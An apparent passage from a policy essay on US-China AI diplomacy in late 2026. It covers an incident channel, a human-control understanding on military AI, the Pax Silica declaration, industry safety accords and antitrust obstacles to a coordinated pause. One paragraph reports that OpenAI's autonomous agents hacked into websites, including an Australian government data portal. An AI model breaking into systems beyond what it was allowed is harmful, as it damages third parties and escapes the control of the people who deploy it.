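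Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. It is hard to see how anyone could, because satellites cannot show whether an officer approved an attack or software launched it. The understanding may still be useful, because both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and a public position makes it easier for officers on either side to resist handing decisions to a machine. But each side would probably keep this promise anyway, so it is weak evidence that they could agree to something that required a sacrifice.

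### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. It is meant to keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites OpenAI's autonomous agents, which hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents like these broke into Chinese infrastructure, the Chinese government might reasonably suspect that Washington had sent them.

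VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet working by mid-November and that officials were still relying on direct contact with one another. There seems to be no public report since then that it has opened. The delay is not very long, given that the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 took about ten weeks to set up.

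Deciding what to send through the channel is harder. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. The governments may also know too little to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has wide powers over technology companies, but several agencies share the oversight and some lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified people work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's records.

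The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing these methods could matter more than the hotline, because a limit on dangerous capabilities would need tests that both governments trusted. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but no public account of its results seems to have appeared.

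The military agreement is also unfinished. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), progress on the memorandum had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Even so, military contacts had grown, and Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year.

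By early December 2026 the record stood as follows:

| Subject | Written commitment? | In operation? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes | Yes, since September | Yes, by taking part |
| AI incident channel | Yes | Not by mid-November | Only against its own intelligence |
| Human control of major military actions | None published | Nothing to operate yet | No method announced |
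| Military crisis memorandum | Promised but not signed | No | Terms unknown |
| Limits on training or chips | No | No | Nothing to check |

### Pax Silica

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced a declaration with nine other countries: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could seriously threaten national security.

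Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that people everywhere should gain from AI. She objected to exclusive blocs and to sorting countries by ideology, much as China's 2023 initiative had done.

The declaration brings in more cooperating states but leaves out the other leading power. It resembles Belfield's proposed agreement among chip suppliers in this respect, but its signatories have not promised to regulate their own frontier developers, as those in his proposal would. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not among the ten signatories, despite their importance to the chip supply chain.

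The group might still be useful later. If the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, a group that already cooperated against chip smuggling could help enforce it. For now, China has good reason to see the declaration as part of the effort to hold it back, so its officials are less likely to believe that limits proposed in Washington are about safety.

### What the companies have promised

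In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and said his company would match that commitment.

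In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If the lead were seven months, American companies could delay by seven months in total before having to race again. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People she spoke to in Washington wanted to be "further ahead" before slowing down, but none could say how far. She thinks they overestimate China by treating its abundant electricity or large number of engineers as equivalent to advanced models. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. Her argument explains why measurements of the gap have so little effect on the debate. It is less convincing if it means that the worry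 is mostly psychological, because China's measured lag is short and an American government could not be sure of regaining a lost lead.

Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes described the accord as voluntary and said it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories include the five American developers with the most compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the chips those developers rent, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

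The accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems but, as Lee and Hedlin point out, does not require them to report anything to a regulator. It also does not limit training. If an auditor found that a company was ignoring its own rules, the government could not use the accord to make the company follow them.

Officials from two Chinese government agencies have visited AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin also describe a framework from Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models into those safe to release in full, those that need staged or restricted access, and those that a developer should hold back until someone has reviewed them. If Chinese developers followed such a scheme, fewer dangerous open-weight models would spread, even without any promise to the United States.

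### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

Amodei's second step, coordination on pace, is the most likely to break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to cut output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the leading developers promised each other not to train larger models for a year, a court could well treat that as an agreement to cut output.

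Arguing that they acted for safety would probably not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from discussing prices with customers before being hired. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court held that rivals cannot defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

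European law applies even more directly to a pause, because it lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it forbids. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies can argue that an agreement brings progress from which consumers benefit, but this defence would be hard to apply to a pause. AI developers who agreed to pause would have a better motive than the carmakers had, but their agreement would restrict technical progress more directly.

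Companies can do a good deal without risking an antitrust violation. Each may slow down on its own, although a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude. They can let in outside evaluators, publish test methods and warn each other about security flaws, none of which has to reduce output. American law also lets them lobby together for regulation, even regulation that would restrict competition.

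Governments can remove most of the obstacle that competition law poses to an agreement between companies. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition lawsuits when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government, and American officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also order a pause, and the companies would then be obeying the law rather than making a pact. Competition law is therefore a serious barrier to a private agreement, but it doesn't do much to explain why the American government has not acted.

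In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of governments and companies. The cartel would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify, so that outsiders could tell military systems from civilian ones. It would not limit AI itself. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products or shut non-members out of their markets. But a state that wanted to hide a military system would have good reason to leave off the mark, so someone would still have to search for unmarked systems.

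### Why talks came before limits

The American and Chinese governments went from a first dialogue to a presidential understanding on military AI in about two months, but neither has agreed to train smaller models or use fewer chips. One explanation is that the leading country sees nothing to gain from limits. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate it at home. This is true for accidents at American companies, but American law can't prevent an accident at a Chinese company. The argument therefore holds only while Washington worries more about losing its lead than about what China might build.

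Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both judgements fit what has happened since.

Chatham House gives verification as another reason, saying that China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This would rule out some agreements but not all, since inspectors could count large sites without seeing any model. The talks also do not seem to have gone far enough for verification to block them, because the two presidents had not yet defined what they wanted to limit.

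On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin and signed the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms control talks. Governments have decades of practice counting missiles, so a lack of inspection methods can hardly explain the absence of limits on nuclear weapons. These three governments seem reluctant to bind themselves in general, and better ways of checking chips would not by themselves change that.

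It may also be too early to expect more from the AI dialogue, which is a few months old. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. Trump has said he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so more may follow. But the 1922 conference took only twelve weeks because its members already wanted to spend less, and the two governments are under no comparable pressure now.

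Chatham House expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious precedent, and it suggests that limits can be slow to follow even a severe crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline within a year but took nearly ten to agree on a limit for the missiles themselves.
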